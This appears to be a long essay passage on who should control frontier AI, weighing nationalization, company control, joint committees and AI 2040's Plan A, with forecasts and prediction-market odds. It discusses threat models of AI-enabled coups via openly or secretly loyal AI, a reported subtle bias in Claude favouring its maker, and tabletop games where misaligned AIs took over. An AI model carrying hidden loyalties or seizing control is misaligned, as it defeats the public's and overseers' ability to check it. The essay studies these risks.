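I think the speech argument is the best of the four. Thierer describes how the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He also mentions that Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Officials with similar power over an AI company could influence what the AI tells people about the war or about the officials themselves.

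A private company could do this too. Kokotajlo described an experiment in which people asked Anthropic's Claude to choose between a job they were passionate about and a better-paid one. Claude was somewhat more likely to recommend the better-paid job when it was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI. Nothing suggests the bias was deliberate, but a company could create one subtle enough to deny, and Kokotajlo expects most voters to be chatting with AIs by the 2028 election. Keeping officials out of the companies doesn't solve this problem. Having several AIs to choose from and knowing how their makers trained them would both help.

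Dean Ball was the main drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, recorded in June 2026, he warned that a government monopoly on the most advanced AI could lead to "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective", whoever was president. He was about to join OpenAI, which had a great deal to lose from nationalization, but he had already criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

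Ball also worries that officials would make bad decisions. He sees society as a system for processing information, in which millions of people separately work out how to deal with each new AI ability. If a small circle of officials decides instead, it will know less and its mistakes will affect everyone. His example is a voluntary government programme, run largely by intelligence agencies, that tests models for 30 days before release. Its details are to be classified, so the agencies could end up testing models that the public doesn't know exist against standards that nobody may disclose. He also recalls that the administration imposed export controls on the most advanced models with about 90 minutes' notice.

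Ball hopes that wide use of AI will protect the companies from the state, because every bank, university and industry that depends on AI will have a reason to oppose confiscation. This is plausible for the models they use, but Ball also says that the most consequential decisions will increasingly concern models that companies use internally before any release. A bank that could still use the released models might not object, or even notice, if officials took control of the unreleased ones.

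### Coups by presidents and by chief executives

Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* avoids much of the argument about whether companies or governments deserve more trust, because it treats the leaders of both as possible usurpers. The report, by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- A head of state or military leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him, so he no longer needs people to cooperate.
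- The leaders of an AI project build systems that are secretly loyal to them and that later end up in the army or government.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking, and use it to gain power over everyone else.

AI that is openly loyal to a leader is mostly a danger from governments, since a president can give respectable reasons for automating his own army. Secretly loyal AI suits a company leader better, as in Kastner's scenario. Exclusive access to advanced AI would help either a president or a company leader.

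A government project would therefore combine two of the three dangers, because the President would have exclusive access to the best AI while he was automating the armed forces. It would also absorb the rival companies whose AIs might have detected what he was doing. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which a country with a single national project couldn't do.

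Leaving AI to the companies could also be dangerous. If one company is far ahead, it has exclusive access too, and the government may be unable to check its AI for hidden loyalties. Forethought wants outsiders to audit for these, and wants developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including the developers themselves and the head of state. Both protections would be useful whoever was in charge, and they are easier to trust if no one person can remove them. Courts and a legislature give the government some advantage here over a company controlled by its founder.

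Nobody has seen an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence comes from reasoning about ordinary coups and from exercises. In one of the AI Futures Project's tabletop games, the developers made AI that did what they intended, but the American president then became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. European governments and many Americans tried to stop him and mostly failed. A single game can't show how likely this is, but it illustrates that making AI do what its developers intend doesn't by itself prevent a dictatorship.

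### Distrust inside a committee

A committee of executives and officials might seem to avoid both kinds of coup. The officials would notice if a chief executive made the AI loyal to himself, and the executives, who understand the technology better, would notice if the President did. This requires only that the members distrust each other enough to keep checking, even if none of them is virtuous.

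But mutual distrust protects the members of the committee better than it protects everyone else. After Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet leaders were so afraid of another Stalin that they arrested Lavrentiy Beria, one of the most likely candidates. The country never went back to terror on the old scale, but ordinary citizens still couldn't vote their leaders out. A committee in charge of superintelligence could similarly prevent any member from becoming a dictator but still rule everyone else dictatorially as a group.

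Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the concentration of power in *AI 2027*'s Oversight Committee undesirable, even though its members mostly behave well. *AI 2040* sums up the two endings of *AI 2027* as extinction and "irreversible concentration of power", so the ending in which humans stay in control still counts as a failure. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that having several companies or countries with superintelligence wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" could form an oligarchy.

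The members of a joint committee also need to stay roughly equal in power. If the President can dismiss half of them, or one executive's engineers do all the training, the other members' suspicions won't matter much. A joint committee is probably safer than one person, chiefly because a conspiracy would need more people, any of whom might reveal it. That helps in an emergency lasting a few months, but it is a poor reason to make the committee permanent.

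### Rules for a government project

If the government does take over, it could at least design the project carefully. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance for *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She had prepared questions but could follow up on whatever came up. Such interviews are a good way to collect ideas, but they can't show which would work.

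The report mentions four priorities for such a project but lists only three. It says the project's leaders should keep assessing how hard it is to control AI that is smarter than people, and keep the option of giving up the race if the evidence looks bad. They should also plan from the beginning for what happens after they succeed, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without provoking an attack. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that this last task might be impossible, in which case she thinks the project should turn to diplomacy.

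She then proposes seven safety features:

- **Information escalation:** technical staff must report dangerous abilities quickly and can formally dissent.
- **Pause protocols:** work stops when risks pass set limits, and both staff and leaders can call an emergency halt.
- **Board oversight:** technical experts can approve or reject new training runs.
- **Audit and risk monitoring:** people who don't manage the risks estimate how large they are.
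- **A geopolitics division:** specialists follow foreign projects and plan for crises, including theft of the weights and a power grab inside the project.
- **A verification project:** engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping an AI agreement.
- **A plan for automated research:** the board limits how much authority AI systems get as they speed up the work.

The rules on information address the danger, present in any large hierarchy, that a warning never reaches someone who can act on it. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, and also whenever they had scaled up a model by a certain amount or it showed an ability on an agreed list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White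 House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A researcher who disagreed with the project's leaders could have a representative argue the case anonymously, and someone would have to resolve the dispute rather than just record it.

This is clearly better than leaking a memo to a newspaper. It would also give the safety staff more influence than they have in any of the main scenarios, since they could at least trigger a temporary halt.

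The board is the most important feature, because it could refuse the President a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it that authority by law. But a president who really wanted the run would try to replace the board. In 2025 President Trump fired members of several boards that Congress had meant to be independent, so a statute alone might not protect the board's experts for long. They would be safer if they had some control that didn't depend on their jobs, for example if a training run couldn't start without keys held by several of them. The President could still seize the data centre, but he would have to do it openly.

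Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI and national security, took a more military view in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, former government hackers, lab researchers and constitutional lawyers. They want controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. They also want an economic "offramp", a plan for eventually sharing the benefits with ordinary Americans.

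The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for this purpose. It is very good at stopping a rogue officer from launching a missile, since at least two people have to act together at each step, but the President can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The President has this power because an attack might leave only minutes to respond. Decisions about what to train a superintelligence to pursue would rarely be that urgent, and the President is the person who most needs to be checked.

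*America's Superintelligence Project* also proposes making the project part of operations that disrupt rival countries' AI efforts. This might give the project more time, but the people building the AI would then work inside a secret sabotage campaign, where outside oversight is weakest and a request for more openness sounds like a threat to security.

### Spreading power out: AI 2040

All the arrangements so far leave a few people in control of the best AI and rely on choosing or restraining them. Critics of Aschenbrenner think he accepted this too quickly. Deogin complains that he fails to consider a pause properly and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail what such cooperation might look like. Its recommended path is Plan A.

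In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. They stop AI development for about six months while they set up ways to check on each other, then let it continue slowly. In the mid-2030s AI reaches the level of top human experts. The countries later pause again until researchers have learned to make more capable systems safe, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

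The plan has four principles. Governments buy time by banning an intelligence explosion. Companies publish all their AI research. The best AI spreads widely, so that dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. And the countries keep their progress reversible by making sure that, if the deal breaks down, they can destroy the data centres they have built since making it.

#### How it weakens the deciding group

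The first three principles work together. A company can't keep a large lead if it publishes its methods and nobody is allowed to use AI to race ahead, so within a few years customers and governments can choose between many similar AIs. The people who run any one developer still decide what it trains, but they no longer decide what everyone else gets, and people can switch if one AI turns out to be dishonest.

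Publishing the research also lets outsiders see which values a company has trained into its AI. Kokotajlo compares this to the list of ingredients on food, which doesn't prove that the food is healthy but is better than relying on the manufacturer's word. Experts could look for a hidden loyalty in the training process, and if somebody found a bias like Claude's apparent preference for Anthropic, the public could check whether the company had put it there. Publication could also reveal that a president had secretly ordered a company to make its AI loyal to him. An audit that only the government could read would expose the company's secrets but not an order like this.

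Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He disagreed because officials or companies could corrupt the auditors, and because a few auditors with limited information would miss things that rivals, academics and angry strangers on the internet would find.

Several smaller measures are meant to keep ordinary people from becoming powerless. The governments limit growth in computing power and robots, and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. People get honest AI advisers that are good at forecasting, and countries can agree not to train AI to be superhumanly persuasive.

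#### What it asks of governments

Plan A still depends on governments. Companies are unlikely to publish their most valuable secrets voluntarily, so the American and Chinese governments would have to make them. Each country would still regulate its own companies, while the others watched and complained. Kokotajlo imagines something closer to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than to a global regulator, and he is annoyed by readers who think the plan creates one. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact without especially trusting each other.

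They would also need to verify the deal. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. This expense seems small compared with the political sacrifice. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, though it would keep its lead in computing power.

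The oddest requirement is that countries promise to make their own data centres easy to destroy. They might give their rivals a kill switch, or build in places where an attack would be less likely to start a war. The United States could put data centres in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. If either side started racing again, the other could destroy the new computing power, returning both roughly to where they were before the deal.

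#### How the authors compare it with other plans

*AI 2040* sets Plan A beside four alternatives that an American president might choose around 2028 or 2029.

| Plan | What the United States does | How it deals with China |
|---|---|---|
| D, the default | Lets companies race through an intelligence explosion | Tries to win the race |
| C, "burn the lead" | Adds safeguards that cost a few months at most | Tries to stay ahead |
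| B | Adds safeguards | Also tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage |
| A | Slows down and publishes its research | Makes a deal that both sides can check |
| S, "shut it all down" | Stops AI development | Makes a deal to stop |

Aschenbrenner's project would use some of America's lead for safety while trying to beat China. It resembles Plan C, or Plan B if it also sabotages foreign rivals. Kokotajlo thinks both plans leave too little time. Neither allows a safeguard that takes longer than America's lead, even if people badly need it, and the secrecy of a race makes it easier for the people in charge to abuse their power.

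He has more sympathy for Plan S, which would avoid much social upheaval. His main objection is that a new president could abandon the shutdown before researchers had learned much about controlling AI. Under Plan A, researchers would at least make progress on that problem while the plan lasted. If he became convinced that countries could keep such a deal for decades, he would lean towards something like Plan S.

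Plan A is still risky. It estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo mentions roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, especially in the first years, when they have the least experience.

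The plan has done better than the alternatives in his team's tabletop games, though the people who wrote it also ran the games. The failures may be more informative. In about two games, players limited computing power without making the research public. They learned little about alignment over the following years, then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AIs took over.

#### Objections

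Openness is the most disputed part. Aschenbrenner wants to guard the labs' algorithmic secrets from China, while *AI 2040* proposes publishing them. Kokotajlo and colleagues would keep the weights private, so that a terrorist could use a model only through a company that can refuse dangerous requests. But readers pointed out in the *AI 2040* discussion that new methods might also make older models with public weights much more dangerous. One of them added that publication can't be undone. A government that keeps research secret can still publish it later. That is a good argument for starting with strong outside audits and publishing more as people learn which methods are dangerous, even though audits are easier to corrupt than publication.

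Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists among the most common criticisms that America would never agree to the deal, that China would never agree to it, and that the authors don't understand that this is a race. Kokotajlo answers that China would benefit because it could catch up in algorithms, and that Americans who don't believe AI could escape control would still have reason to fear a dictatorship or a world war. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted some of the burdens.

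A government willing to confront the companies might prefer to seize them. In a comment on *AI 2040*, Csaba Tóth imagines an election in which AI is the main issue and each candidate tries to sound tougher than the other. A takeover would be much easier to explain than a plan for publishing research and building data centres in Mongolia. This objection is hard to dismiss because Plan A needs a state strong enough to make the companies give up their secrets, but restrained enough not to seize the companies or keep the secrets for itself.

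In an interview, Kokotajlo said he didn't think full transparency would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. People might see what the president was doing and still be unable to stop him, particularly if his AI-run army was already working. Kokotajlo claims that power would be less concentrated under Plan A than under the other plans that lead to superintelligence, but he doesn't promise that it would be less concentrated than it is today.

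Some critics worry that monitoring chips would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments wouldn't need to watch people's phones and laptops. To train one leading model on such devices, someone would have to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and could hardly do it in secret. Inspecting a few large data centres would be much less intrusive than the surveillance these critics fear.

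The economic changes may be a greater threat to ordinary people's power. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs. The dividend makes people rich by today's standards, but those who live on it can't go on strike as workers can. Kokotajlo acknowledges that a government has less reason to listen to its citizens when it no longer needs their work or taxes. Voters would have to act early, while they still had power, to make the dividend very hard to take away.

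In the scenario, voters in the mid-2030s use reliable lie detectors to check whether politicians are telling the truth. Kokotajlo admits that rulers could instead use them to find disloyal officials while refusing to take the test themselves. He would still allow many companies to build them, because a ban might leave the only working lie detectors in a secret government laboratory.

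## How likely is each branch, and how have the predictions held up?

Most of the dated predictions about the state's role have not reached their deadlines. Aschenbrenner predicted a government project by 2028, and nearly all the political steps in *AI 2027* happen in 2027. But both scenarios make some claims about 2026, and a few of their later predictions could already have begun to come true.

| Claim | Due | The record to early December 2026 | Verdict |
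|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: a sombre Washington openly debates a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 or 2027 | Open argument about who should own and control AI companies, but in a cheerful White House | Partly met |
| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Several federal AI efforts, none of which clearly qualifies | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: the leading labs "voluntarily" merge | By 2028 | Rival labs signed a joint accord as separate companies | Not yet due |
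| Aschenbrenner: Congress provides trillions for chips and power | By 2028 | Federal agencies committed about $5 billion to using AI in science | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: the public learns that China has infiltrated the labs | No date, but probably before the project | Gladstone AI called the labs almost certainly penetrated, which is an assessment and not a spy scandal | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: defence contracts with the leading company grow quietly | Late 2026 | OpenAI gained a Pentagon deal and Anthropic lost its own, very publicly | Partly met |
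| Kokotajlo and colleagues: one US company is three to nine months ahead | Throughout 2026 | The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with other suppliers | Doubtful |

Aschenbrenner was right that people would argue openly about state control. In June President Trump told reporters that a public stake in the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Three days later the R Street Institute published Thierer's case against government control, and in October Ackerman called for nationalization. But they argued about profits, jobs, free speech and the power of a few rich men, and none of them proposed a crash programme to build AGI before China does.

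Aschenbrenner expected officials to be frightened, and so far he seems to have been wrong about that too. On 29 September Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, at an event where his officials celebrated a "Golden Age", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The United States and China had just agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading". A president who thinks he is comfortably ahead has much less reason to start a Manhattan Project, though the prediction still has another year to come true.

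The claim about defence contracts is harder to judge. In *AI 2027*, only bureaucracy slows the Pentagon's growing business with OpenBrain. In 2026, one leading company moved closer to the military while another fought it in two courts. If the contracts did grow quietly towards the end of the year, outsiders might not know for some time.

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and they treat its lead of three to nine months more as a premise than as a forecast. Still, that lead gives OpenBrain much of its bargaining power in the story. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it acted as though several companies' models were good enough, which is evidence against a large lead in the models companies sell. But the lead that matters most in the story is in models a company uses internally, which outsiders can't easily compare.

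### Has The Project already begun?

The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is the federal programme that looks most like an early version of The Project. Federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Companies contribute in the hope of earning revenue later, according to *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026). This is a partnership between the state and private firms, as Aschenbrenner predicted.

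But its purpose is to use AI to speed up other research, not to build AGI, so the government is acting here mostly as a user of AI. Funding comes to about $18 million per project, and the total is 0.5% of the cost of the trillion-dollar cluster that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, sounds much more like The Project. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called Anthropic "hostile" in a memo. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

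Trump has been trying to rebrand all AI as "super intelligence" (Croxton, *'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), so the Force is roughly an AI task force. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, and it is supposed to consult consumers and religious organizations. That seems an odd membership for a Manhattan-style project. Trump described its job as coordinating the federal effort, but at its launch he didn't say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It is only a committee of officials unless it gets authority over training runs, in which case people may look back on October 2026 as the start of The Project.

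Officials have come closest to real influence over the labs by testing models before release. On 5 May the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI centre early access to their models, according to the accounting firm EY. An executive order on 2 June directed the National Security Agency and other agencies to set up classified tests of advanced models, as Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

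Yet if we judge control by who prevails in a disagreement, the companies came out ahead on that order. In an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access before publication. The White House dropped that draft after the industry complained, and under the final version the government asks for a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

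They also kept the main decisions in September, when Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means it can't be enforced in court. He also suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". OpenBrain's Oversight Committee also has about ten members, but it can shut down an AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

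The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told CNBC that pacing progress sometimes meant "not training a model". OpenAI publicly presented decisions to halt a release or not train a model as its own.

Whether any of this counts as The Project depends on which of Aschenbrenner's sentences we use. Situational Awareness predicts "some form of government AGI project" and expects the national security state to get heavily involved "in one form or another". Classified testing by the National Security Agency arguably meets the second description already. But on the same pages, it also predicts that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure location and that someone will build a trillion-dollar cluster in record time, and nothing like that has happened publicly. A defender could cite the loose predictions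 if government involvement stays mild and the specific ones if it doesn't, and so claim the forecast was right in almost any future.

Agreeing on a test now would be fairer. One possible test is whether, by the end of 2028, the government can start or stop the leading lab's next big training run against the lab's wishes. Aschenbrenner's prediction could clearly fail this test, and the programmes of 2026 don't meet it.

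### Executives and the President on nationalization

AI executives began to talk openly about nationalization in the days around the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Altman took questions on X that weekend, just after OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal, and wrote that it had long seemed to him "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He had thought about nationalization but didn't find it very likely "on the current trajectory", and he wanted a close partnership instead.

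Altman needed the government's goodwill, and he needed his own staff to accept the new contract. About 100 of them had signed a letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Praising a government project in principle while calling it unlikely is a fairly easy way to sound public-spirited. Casey Newton, co-host of the podcast Hard Fork, thought that Altman didn't want nationalization, at least for now, and that a deal with the Pentagon might ease some of the pressure on the industry.

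During the same session, someone asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access if it built AGI. Katherine Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said no and added, "We control which models we deploy". That may accurately describe the contracts, but it offers little protection against an order under the Defense Production Act, which a president could issue without OpenAI's consent.

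Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said at a summit held by the venture capital firm a16z that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, the result would be nationalization. He used a slur for anyone who doubted it. Karp was telling other companies to cooperate with the US military, one of the best customers for Palantir's software. His prediction did badly in its first test. When Anthropic refused the military, the government tried to expel it from federal work instead of taking it over. But the prediction may depend on job losses that have not yet come.

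Wilkins reported in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that Musk replied "Good point" on social media. It's hard to tell whether he was warning against nationalization or just expecting it. He would gain if the state took over his competitors OpenAI and Anthropic, and lose if it took over his own company, xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

Trump's remarks matter more than any of these because he could act on them. In June he raised the idea of public stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026) describes a proposal under which OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, while Anthropic stayed out. OpenAI could lose much less by giving away some shares than by losing control. Trump also has reason to leave the companies' managers alone, because investment in data centres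 has been lifting the economy and the stock market, and a seizure could frighten investors.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of a government takeover range from about 14% to more than 60%, mostly because they ask about different things.

Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, has a market on whether the US government will take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. The price was 37% on 18 March 2026, according to the market tracker PredictMarketCap (2026). It moved between 34% and 43% in April, and was 40% when Octagon AI, another tracker, analysed it.

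Very few people traded in this Kalshi market, so its price is weaker evidence than it looks, even though traders stand to lose money. Octagon AI counted 419 contracts in total, and each pays at most a dollar, so together they could pay out no more than $419. The price fell nine points on 16 April and rose nine points two days later, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either move. Octagon AI's own model also gives 40%, but its analysis treats Trump's presidency as a future possibility, so I wouldn't count the model as a second opinion.

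Manifold, where people bet with play money, has questions about individual companies. The table lists some of them beside the Kalshi market and the Metaculus question from 2025.

| Company | Site | What has to happen | Deadline | Chance | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any private AI company or project | Kalshi | Government takes operational control | Before 2030 | 40% | April 2026 |
| Any US AI company or project | Metaculus | Government takes control | Before 2029 | 20% | October 2025 |
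| OpenAI | Manifold | Government has dominant managerial authority over the company or its major technologies | Before 2030 | 21% | Early 2026 |
| Anthropic | Manifold | Government manages the company or can override its leaders on core decisions | By the end of 2027 | 14% | April 2026 |
| xAI | Manifold | "Soft nationalization" | By the start of 2030 | 55% | Early 2025 |
| xAI | Manifold | "Hard nationalization" | By the start of 2030 | 30% | Early 2025 |

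The xAI figures, from Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, show the effect of the definition most clearly, because the company and the deadline are the same in both rows. Changing "hard" nationalization to "soft" adds 25 percentage points. Another version of the question, from mid-2025, has the same gap for frontier AI companies not on its list, with 64% for soft nationalization and 39% for hard.

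If the yearly risk stayed constant, extending the Metaculus deadline by one year would raise its forecast from 20% to only about 25%, still well below Kalshi's 40%. The rest of the gap could come from differences in wording, news in the months between the two figures, or how few people traded on Kalshi.

Some definitions of nationalization exclude what the scenarios predict. One Manifold question about the nationalization of AI labs doesn't count a relationship like the one between the government and military contractors. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to have a relationship with the Pentagon roughly like Boeing's, so the question could resolve "no" even if he is right about The Project.

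A market can also resolve to yes when the government doesn't control a leading developer. In Kastner's scenario, traders would probably count the committee that reports to the President as government control, though the AI secretly obeys the company's chief executive. Kalshi's rule covers any private AI company, so a federal rescue of a failing startup might count even if no leading developer were affected.

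Traders on Manifold now think a government takeover of OpenAI is less likely than they once did. In *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, they put the chance at 37% in late 2024 and 21% in early 2026. The shorter time left before 2030 should have lowered the figure to about 30% anyway, but the rest of the drop suggests that traders changed their minds. The market's chart also shows a 15-point rise when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. At least some traders apparently raised their estimates because they had read him, so these forecasts are not fully independent of his.

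Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* had a probability of 14%, but it had only four traders, so this is little more than a few people's opinion. On an earlier Manifold question, the probability of government control of Anthropic before 2030 was 23%.

Based on these numbers, I estimate perhaps a one in four chance that the US government formally takes control of a leading AI developer before 2030. I give the figures near 20% more weight than Kalshi's because more people contributed to them and Kalshi's market covers any AI company. The government is considerably more likely to gain influence through contracts, testing and oversight, and on a loose definition it already has.

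The other three quarters of the probability covers chief executives staying in charge, joint committees like OpenBrain's, AI that obeys nobody, and slow progress that leaves little worth taking over. For the next year or so, the most likely arrangement is the present one, in which companies decide what to train while officials test their models and sometimes threaten the companies.

These forecasts also mix futures in which AGI arrives before 2030 with futures in which it doesn't. If the two were equally likely, and the government would take over a developer only if AGI arrived, a 20% chance overall would mean a 40% chance in the futures with AGI, which the scenarios describe. The forecasting workshop's 34% for a government-led project is conditional in this way, because participants assumed that AI able to greatly speed up research would arrive.
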